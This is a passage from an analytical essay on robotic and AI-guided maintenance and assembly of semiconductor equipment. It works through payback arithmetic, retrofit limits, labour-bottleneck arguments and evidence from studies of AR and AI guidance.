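| Validation with digital twins | A trial run on a computer model of the machine |

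Work on the second and third priorities has begun. In June 2026, a SEMI task force in Japan started writing a guide to communication between maintenance robots and other equipment. The task force planned for approval on 15 December, according to SEMI's *Guide for Maintenance Robot Communications* (2026). The guide will describe the general concept and suggest later standards, so detailed specifications are still to come.

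### Are standards really the obstacle?

SEMI concludes that the remaining challenge is interoperability, not technology. Kim agrees, and adds that PM automation is still confined to isolated pilot projects. The history of wafer handling supports their view. When the industry moved to 300 mm wafers around 2000, companies agreed on a standard pod and port, so one overhead transport system could serve machines from any maker. Full factory automation then spread quickly in 300 mm fabs, according to David Francis of Cimetrix, which sells software for connecting factory equipment.

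Robots have also done some maintenance on machines that suit them, as with Dextro and the exchange of edge rings under vacuum. In both cases one toolmaker could match the robot to the machine. A fab that wants one robot to service etchers from several makers doesn't have that advantage. Asia Business Daily reports that differences between machines make it hard to agree on how much a robot must lift, how much space it needs and how it should approach the machine.

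However, the survey is weak evidence that the technology is ready. SEMI develops standards and told participants that their answers would guide that work, so companies that already cared about standards were probably more likely to reply. The respondents represented companies that make, equip or supply fabs, so they are well placed to judge whether a machine is awkward to service, but not necessarily what a robot will be able to do in five years. They answered in the summer of 2025, before the best results so far with learned policies.

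How much a machine's design hinders robotic servicing depends on how capable the robot is. Technicians service today's machines without reference marks or blind-mate connectors, and a robot with a technician's hands and judgement could do the same. Describing equipment as "not designed for automation" therefore also implies that robots are not yet good enough to service it. Improving either the robot or the machine reduces what is required of the other.

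Standards would help most with repeated work on parts whose position and shape engineers know in advance, and much less with a stuck liner or a leak with no obvious source. SEMI's claim is reasonable for scheduled part replacement but too optimistic for repair. It also leaves out money, which may matter more than standards or technology when a toolmaker builds only a few dozen machines of one type.

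### The cost of automating a small series

Suppose a task takes a technician 40 hours on each machine, the toolmaker builds 50 machines a year, and labour costs $100 an hour. Automating the task would save 40 × 50 × $100, or $200,000 a year. If designing the fixtures, programming the robot and testing the result cost $2 million, the project would take ten years to pay for itself. If AI reduced that cost to $200,000, the project would take one year.

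These figures are illustrative, and they leave out a good deal. The toolmaker also has to buy the robot, its end effectors and its sensors, and keep them working. After any change to the process, engineers need to show that the machines still meet their specifications, a step called requalification. If H is the cost of the hardware, E the cost of engineering, S the yearly saving in labour and M the yearly cost of upkeep and requalification, the time to repay the investment is:

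t = (E + H)/(S − M)

The table assumes $300,000 for hardware and $50,000 a year for upkeep and requalification.

| Case | Engineering | Hardware | Net saving per year | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional engineering, no other costs | $2,000,000 | – | $200,000 | 10 |
| AI-assisted engineering, no other costs | $200,000 | – | $200,000 | 1 |
| AI-assisted, with other costs | $200,000 | $300,000 | $150,000 | 3.3 |
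| The same, but the robot does only 60% of the work | $200,000 | $300,000 | $70,000 | 7.1 |

Once engineering is cheap, the main costs are the hardware and the work that the robot can't do. If the toolmaker replaces the module with a new design after three years, even the investment that takes 3.3 years to repay loses money, unless the toolmaker can reuse the robot for the new version. Reuse is one of the best arguments for learned policies and general-purpose arms, because the toolmaker can spread the cost of one arm over ten different tasks.

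The payback time also depends on the labour rate. ASML's salary for an EUV assembler is about €31 to €35 an hour, assuming 1,700 working hours a year. A rate of $100 an hour therefore includes a generous allowance for shift pay, training, cleanroom space and other overheads. At $50 an hour, the third case in the table would take ten years to repay.

Counting only labour savings can also underestimate a robot's benefit. A robot might make fewer mistakes, or shorten the time a machine spends in an expensive cleanroom. A maintenance robot can save valuable production time, so it may pay for itself when an assembly robot with the same abilities would not.

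It is hard to say how much AI can reduce the engineering bill. It can already write robot programs, run simulations and compare layouts, and the cost of these should keep falling. It does less to reduce the cost of machining a fixture, running test wafers or waiting for a customer to approve a change. If half of the $2 million went on those, free design and programming would still leave a bill of $1 million and a repayment time of five years.

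In early 2018, Tesla had filled its Model 3 factory with robots and was well behind its target of 5,000 cars a week. In April Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake, and Tesla gave some of the work back to people. One robot had trouble picking up fluffy fibreglass mats and laying them on battery packs. Tesla then found that the cars didn't need the mats, so it removed them from the design instead of improving the robot. A maker of 50 machines has far less room for an expensive mistake than Tesla, which could plan to spread its costs over about 260,000 cars a year.

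### Installed machines and new ones

Some features of a robot-ready machine are much easier to add later than others. A technician can screw on a plate with reference marks beside an opening during a scheduled clean, and captive bolts may fit the existing threads. But moving the connectors to the back of a unit requires new wiring, and sliding rails need space that the frame may not have.

The fab also has to stop the machine and then check that it still works as before. Inside a process chamber, even a slightly different gap or material can change the plasma. Fabs want identical chambers to give identical results, so they may be reluctant to modify some and not others. Fabs have more than 100,000 Lam chambers. If upgrading each one added eight hours of downtime, the lost production would cost more than $1.6 billion, assuming $2,000 an hour. Upgrading chambers during cleans that were already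 due would avoid much of this cost, but the whole upgrade would take longer.

Designing new machines for robots is easier than modifying old ones, because the designer can still choose the layout, but replacing the old ones takes time. If machines last 20 years and sales stay steady, robot-ready models would make up only about 40% of those in use eight years after the first deliveries. A new fab could move much faster by installing only robot-ready machines from the start. Adrien Plouffe, an automation engineer at GlobalFoundries, told Semiconductor Engineering that companies already build automation into their most advanced fabs from the start. He also expects robots to extend the life of existing fabs, but the jobs he named were logistics, inspection, process controls and safety, which don't require taking a machine apart.

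Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are discussing a common charging system for mobile robots in fabs, an unusual step for such close rivals, according to Chen's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (2026). EconoTimes' *Working-Level Staff at Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Discuss Shared Fab Robot* (2026) reports that the talks include SEMI and cover batteries, charging stations, connectors and the software that manages them. A common charger would let a fab mix robots from several makers, which could be especially useful in older fabs where people still carry wafer containers by hand.

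As of November 2026, the companies had no approved specification or schedule and had not decided which components the standard should include. A charger is also one of the simpler things to standardize, because no toolmaker has to change its machines. Agreeing on a docking port or a set of bolts would probably take longer.

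## Would a shortage of human hands still limit toolmaking directed by AI?

Even if AI did all of a toolmaker's engineering, from designing machines to working out why a module failed its leak test, people or robots would still have to lay the seals, route the hoses and lower the mirrors into place. If robots couldn't do this, a shortage of technicians might limit the supply of chipmaking machines, and therefore of the chips that AI runs on.

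The argument has four premises:

1. Building and servicing chipmaking machines takes a lot of hands-on work.
2. Robots will not soon do all of that work.
3. Toolmakers cannot quickly redesign their machines to eliminate the rest.
4. Toolmakers cannot quickly find enough capable people, or guide less capable people through the work.

If all four are true, human labour caps the number of machines even when AI does the engineering for almost nothing.

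### How strong are the premises?

ASML had about 21 manufacturing and supply chain staff for every system it sold in 2025 (11,124 people and 535 systems), not counting its suppliers' staff. Some of these people are planners and buyers, and technicians spend part of the day reading instructions, filling in records and looking for the causes of faults. ASML doesn't publish how much of its staff's time goes on such work, but if it were half and AI did all of it, the same people could build twice as many machines without any robots.

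The best reason to doubt that robots will soon do everything is that small failure rates add up over a long job. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest objection to this view in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that hardware is not the obstacle, because people have done skilled work through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. An AI that could do every remote job, including real-time control, could therefore operate a robot too.

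JET's record supports Binder's view on bolts, plugs and tiles. However, an AI could be an excellent engineer without being good at controlling a robot. Binder notes that AI systems already produce original proofs of long-standing mathematical problems, yet robots still drop pegs. AI's ability to control robots has lagged behind its reasoning for several years and could do so for several more.

Redesigning machines to need less manual work also looks slow. Companies in SEMI's survey expected full automation of preventive maintenance to take about eight years, and fabs keep their machines for decades. But the respondents probably assumed that human engineers would do the redesigning. Toolmakers have also eliminated some manual jobs, for example by having machines exchange edge rings under vacuum. Binder argues that production demands dexterity today because people designed every process around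 workers with hands. An AI could produce new designs quickly, but a fab would still have to test them on real wafers. The premise that the work needs human hands is therefore strong for machines already in fabs and much weaker for new ones.

The time it takes to train people would be a bigger problem than the number needed. JET's operators could need two years to reach expert level. Even if ASML's manufacturing, support and sales staff grew tenfold, they would number about 214,000, less than 1% of the roughly 30 million people who work in manufacturing in the European Union. Suppliers would also have to grow, but toolmakers would have plenty of applicants if AI were replacing workers elsewhere.

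### How many more machines could the same people build?

A workforce that works L hours a year, on machines that take h hours each, builds L/h machines a year. If robots, redesign or better planning remove a share a of the hours, each machine takes (1 − a)h hours, and the same workforce can build more machines by a factor of:

1/(1 − a)

The same workforce could build twice as many machines if automation removed half the human hours each one takes, 10 times as many if it removed 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. The last few per cent matter most, because going from 90% to 99% multiplies output by ten, as much as going from nothing to 90%. Output could therefore rise a lot even if every premise of the argument for a labour limit holds. Binder uses the same arithmetic to argue against a labour bottleneck. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before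 it needed more workers, and by then somebody would probably have automated the remaining task.

A 20-fold margin would last a little over four years if production doubled every year, and more than 30 years if it grew by 10% a year.

The formula gives an upper bound because it assumes that any worker can do the work that remains. Suppose a machine takes 900 hours of general assembly and 100 hours of mounting coated mirrors, which only specialists can do. A toolmaker with 90,000 hours a year from general technicians and 10,000 from specialists can build 100 machines a year. If robots take over all the general assembly, they remove 90% of the labor, and the formula gives a limit of 1,000 machines a year. But the specialists still have time to mount mirrors for only 100.

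| What the general technicians do next | Machines per year |
|---|---|
| They cannot mount mirrors | 100 |
| One in ten retrains fully | 190 |
| All of them mount mirrors at half a specialist's speed | 550 |
| All of them mount mirrors at full speed | 1,000 |

A planner could find the real limit by calculating the output that each skill allows and taking the lowest figure. The example also shows the weak point in Binder's argument, which relies on workers freed from other tasks to fill the shortage. This works well if the remaining job is a simple one like tightening bolts, but badly if it takes two years to learn. However, the freed workers don't need to be as good as the specialists, since even at half the speed they raise output more than fivefold.

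A similar calculation applies to the time from the start of a build to the end. If a build takes T weeks, and a share b of that time becomes s times faster, the new time is:

T × ((1 − b) + b/s)

Robots can't make a job shorter than the steps they don't speed up, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a machine takes 26 weeks to build, 13 of them for handwork and 13 for pumping down, warming up and testing. If robots did the handwork ten times faster, the build would take 14.3 weeks. Even if they did it instantly, the build would take 13 weeks, half the original time. Similarly, if an etcher clean stops the machine for 14.5 hours, five of them for handwork, instant handwork would still leave 9.5 hours of downtime.

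This floor limits how soon a machine is ready, but it doesn't limit how many a toolmaker can build at once. At 26 weeks each, 100 machines a year occupy 50 assembly bays. At 14.3 weeks, 1,000 machines a year would occupy 275, so ten times the output would need 5.5 times the cleanroom space, which is expensive but possible. The floor is a bigger problem for new designs. If a new model needs five successive rounds of building and testing, it will take at least 65 weeks, even if AI redesigns it overnight each time.

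### Guiding people through the work

A toolmaker could have AI guide people with less training instead of waiting for robots. The worker would wear a headset with a camera. An AI model would compare the image with the procedure, mark the next bolt in the worker's view or name it aloud, and warn the worker when they reach for the wrong one. Toolmakers already use a version of this in which a human expert guides the worker remotely.

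In March 2020, travel bans stopped ASML from flying experts to its customers' fabs, so a task force of more than 100 people quickly set up remote guidance using smartphones and Microsoft's HoloLens headset. Wolff Zatezalo (2020) reports in *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* that the team completed its first full service action on 20 March. ASML later had 75 of the headsets in use worldwide, according to Microsoft.

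Jared Fredrick, a support manager at ASML, told Wolff Zatezalo that some people in the field have "good hands" but lack some of the skills for a particular job, while others have "expert eyes". The headset lets the company combine the two. His colleague Keith Braunmueller thought it was clearly useful for unexpected faults, where a response had previously taken at least 24 hours, but less useful for complex jobs planned in advance. Secrecy was another obstacle, as Fredrick said it was "very taboo" to have a camera in a customer's fab.

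Other companies have also used headsets or smart glasses to service chipmaking equipment. Tokyo Electron used augmented-reality glasses during the pandemic to start up machines and find faults, according to an interview published by SEMI. Zeiss uses headsets for both routine and emergency service of chip equipment. Customers of the Japanese toolmaker Accretech wear smart glasses while its engineers advise on repairs, according to the company's *Remote Service (AGRS)* page.

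These accounts come from the companies and give no error rates. They mostly describe experts helping people who already know how to work on the machines, so they are weak evidence that a newcomer could do the same. BCG, a consultancy, reports that when a European rail operator used its software with headsets, experienced technicians became 20% more efficient within a month, and newer ones nearly 30%. That would be useful, but it is much smaller than the tenfold increase from removing 90% of the hours.

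Controlled studies better show what guidance can do for novices. In *TanCRAFT*, Mokhtar, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) tested people on a tangram, a puzzle in which seven flat pieces form a picture. Their system tracks pieces from above, predicts where a moving piece is going, and sounds a warning if it doesn't belong there. The warnings cut the average number of mistakes from 4.9 to 0.9. They also worked better than warnings given after a mistake, which matters when a mistake could chip a ceramic part.

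Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, gave 12 students a headset with an AI guide for three simple kitchen tasks and applying a tourniquet. The students succeeded far more often with the guide, but took longer. Without it, they had only the task's name and a short description of the goal, so some of the gain may come from having any instructions at all.

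*Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* reports a 2026 study in which 29 operating-room nurses assembled instruments with either an AR headset or the paper manual that hospitals normally use. The headset made them faster but did not significantly reduce errors. It mainly helped nurses who had used the instruments fewer than four times.

The largest trial was in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Half could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Access to the models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks.

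| Study | Novices or workers | Compared with | Result with AI or headset guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokhtar and colleagues | 20 | No guidance | 70% finished the puzzle, up from 45% |
| Bellos and colleagues | 12 | Task name and goal | 70% succeeded first time, up from 20% |
| Surgical instrument study | 29 | Paper manual | Faster, errors about the same |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

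Guidance helped most in short tasks where the main difficulty was knowing what to do next and people otherwise had little or no guidance. Toolmakers already have detailed procedures, so their gain would probably be closer to the nurses' than to the students'.

AI guidance may still have helped people in the biology trial. Those with AI got further in 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, a problem that better models should reduce. Participants also typed their questions into a laptop, and no AI watched their hands. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a hand movement by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

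Some skills are hard to pass on even with a perfect adviser. A technician who starts a bolt crookedly feels it bind within a fraction of a second, and can ruin the thread before anyone finishes warning them. The system that Mokhtar and colleagues built predicts where a piece will go nine video frames ahead, or about a second, but not how hard a hand is pressing. A camera also can't see whether a cloth is rubbing through a protective coating, and advice can't steady the hands of someone holding a brittle ring at arm's length. People learn these skills by practising. Wolff Zatezalo similarly writes that a headset could turn someone into a master chess player but not a star of American football.

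Better tools can reduce the need for such skills. A powered screwdriver that stops at the right torque requires less feel, and a guide rail requires less steadiness. Many features that make a machine easier for robots to work on would therefore also let more people work on it. The two gains multiply, so if robots removed 80% of the hours and guided newcomers tripled the number of people able to do the rest, output could rise 15-fold.

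### Three expectations about growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, don't expect a shortage of robots to stop an industrial boom from starting. In *The industrial explosion* (2025), they describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, before robots take over. In a January 2026 podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also put the human stage first, followed by robot factories that can copy themselves and then manufacturing with atomic precision. They discuss the case for an economy that eventually doubles every week.

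On this view, growth starts with human labour but isn't limited by it. Much then depends on how much better people work under AI direction. David Manheim, another researcher, objected that the essay may underestimate the gain because it assumes that workers' quality follows a bell curve, while the best workers may be many times better than the average. At JET, the experts were only modestly faster than a newer operator when nothing went wrong, but the longest interruptions all happened under a trainee. AI direction might therefore do more to prevent and resolve hold-ups than to speed up routine work.

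A trial in a real factory would be the most relevant test of Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. If newcomers with AI guidance could do most of an experienced technician's work within a few months, the shortage of people would largely disappear. If they still needed two years, the first stage would contribute much less in toolmaking than in fields such as construction.

Binder expects faster growth than most economists do, but only once AI can do all human cognitive work, and he says current systems are not close to that. Using US data on what 402 industries buy from each other, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, though the first doubling would take several years because the robots and factories don't exist yet. The data show how much steel or machinery an industry needs, but not how long it takes someone to learn to mount a mirror.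 Evidence that a few essential jobs are hard both to automate and to retrain people for would count against his forecast, especially if those jobs were in industries that every other industry depends on.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots and 570,000 robot arms in 2025. If robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027, the report considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Precision gearboxes are the part that would limit production most. New factories would take 6 to 9 months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

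Recent news is broadly consistent with rapid growth. Humanoid production in China could rise by 94% in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*, and one maker, Unitree, has committed to expanding its capacity to 75,000 a year. At that 94% rate, production would double in just over a year, about half as fast as the recent trend that Denain and Rivière report. However, most real-world projects were still small trials at the end of 2025, and subsidies and strategic investments drove many of them, according to Wang's *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited* (2026).

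Toolmakers need few robots. Supplying one robot arm for each member of ASML's manufacturing, support and sales staff would take less than 4% of the arms made in 2025, so the supply of robots would not limit toolmaking. A forecast of millions of humanoids is little evidence that any of them can lay a seal.

Rodney Brooks, who argues that robots cannot learn dexterity from video alone, is still the best-known sceptic. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he says it may still improve markedly. In August 2026 he argued in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that hardware takes decades to spread. For example, he saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway in 1987, yet the leading robotaxi company still has only a few thousand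 cars in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that such cycles are getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake".

He writes that no humanoid company has shown a robot hand grasping things it cannot see or handling several small objects at once, and that the robots in live demonstrations are teleoperated. Live, unassisted demonstrations of these skills would be strong evidence against his view, particularly if the robots then kept working for months in a factory.

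Even if Brooks is right about human-like hands, he may be too pessimistic about toolmaking. A toolmaker can give a robot a special gripper for each job, and it needs hundreds or thousands of robots rather than millions. It also controls the machine's design. Tokyo Electron, for example, is using Nvidia's software to train maintenance robots on digital copies of its machines, because the configurations vary, according to Evertiq's *Tokyo Electron Nvidia expand collaboration for agentic AI robotics* (2026). Samsung will evaluate fab robots in 2027, and several South Korean robot makers are preparing to compete, according to 이. That evaluation should provide better evidence than humanoid sales or past technologies. The most informative result would be the share of maintenance hours the robots save, after subtracting the time people spend helping them.

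### Robots that build robots

Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji where robots assemble other robots without lights, heating or human supervision, according to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025). This has not led to runaway growth in robot production. Worldwide production of robot arms has recently been doubling only about every eight years because demand has grown slowly, according to the figures from Denain and Rivière.

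If demand soared, robots could build more robots, making them cheaper and more plentiful, but that alone would hardly raise the limit on toolmaking, which depends on the share of the work that robots can do. If robots couldn't fit hoses, for example, people would still have to do it, however many robots there were.

They could help indirectly in two ways. Cheaper robots make it worthwhile to automate more small jobs. In the earlier example of a task on 50 machines a year, cutting the hardware cost from $300,000 to $30,000 would reduce the repayment time from 3.3 years to about 1.5. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks, but that assumes it replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock and needs no special engineering. Denain and Rivière point out that robots at work also produce data for training better policies. Warehouse data would probably do little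 to help robots handle O-rings, so toolmakers would have to collect much of their own.

Even if robots and guided workers supplied all the hands that toolmakers needed, parts, materials or testing time might limit output first.
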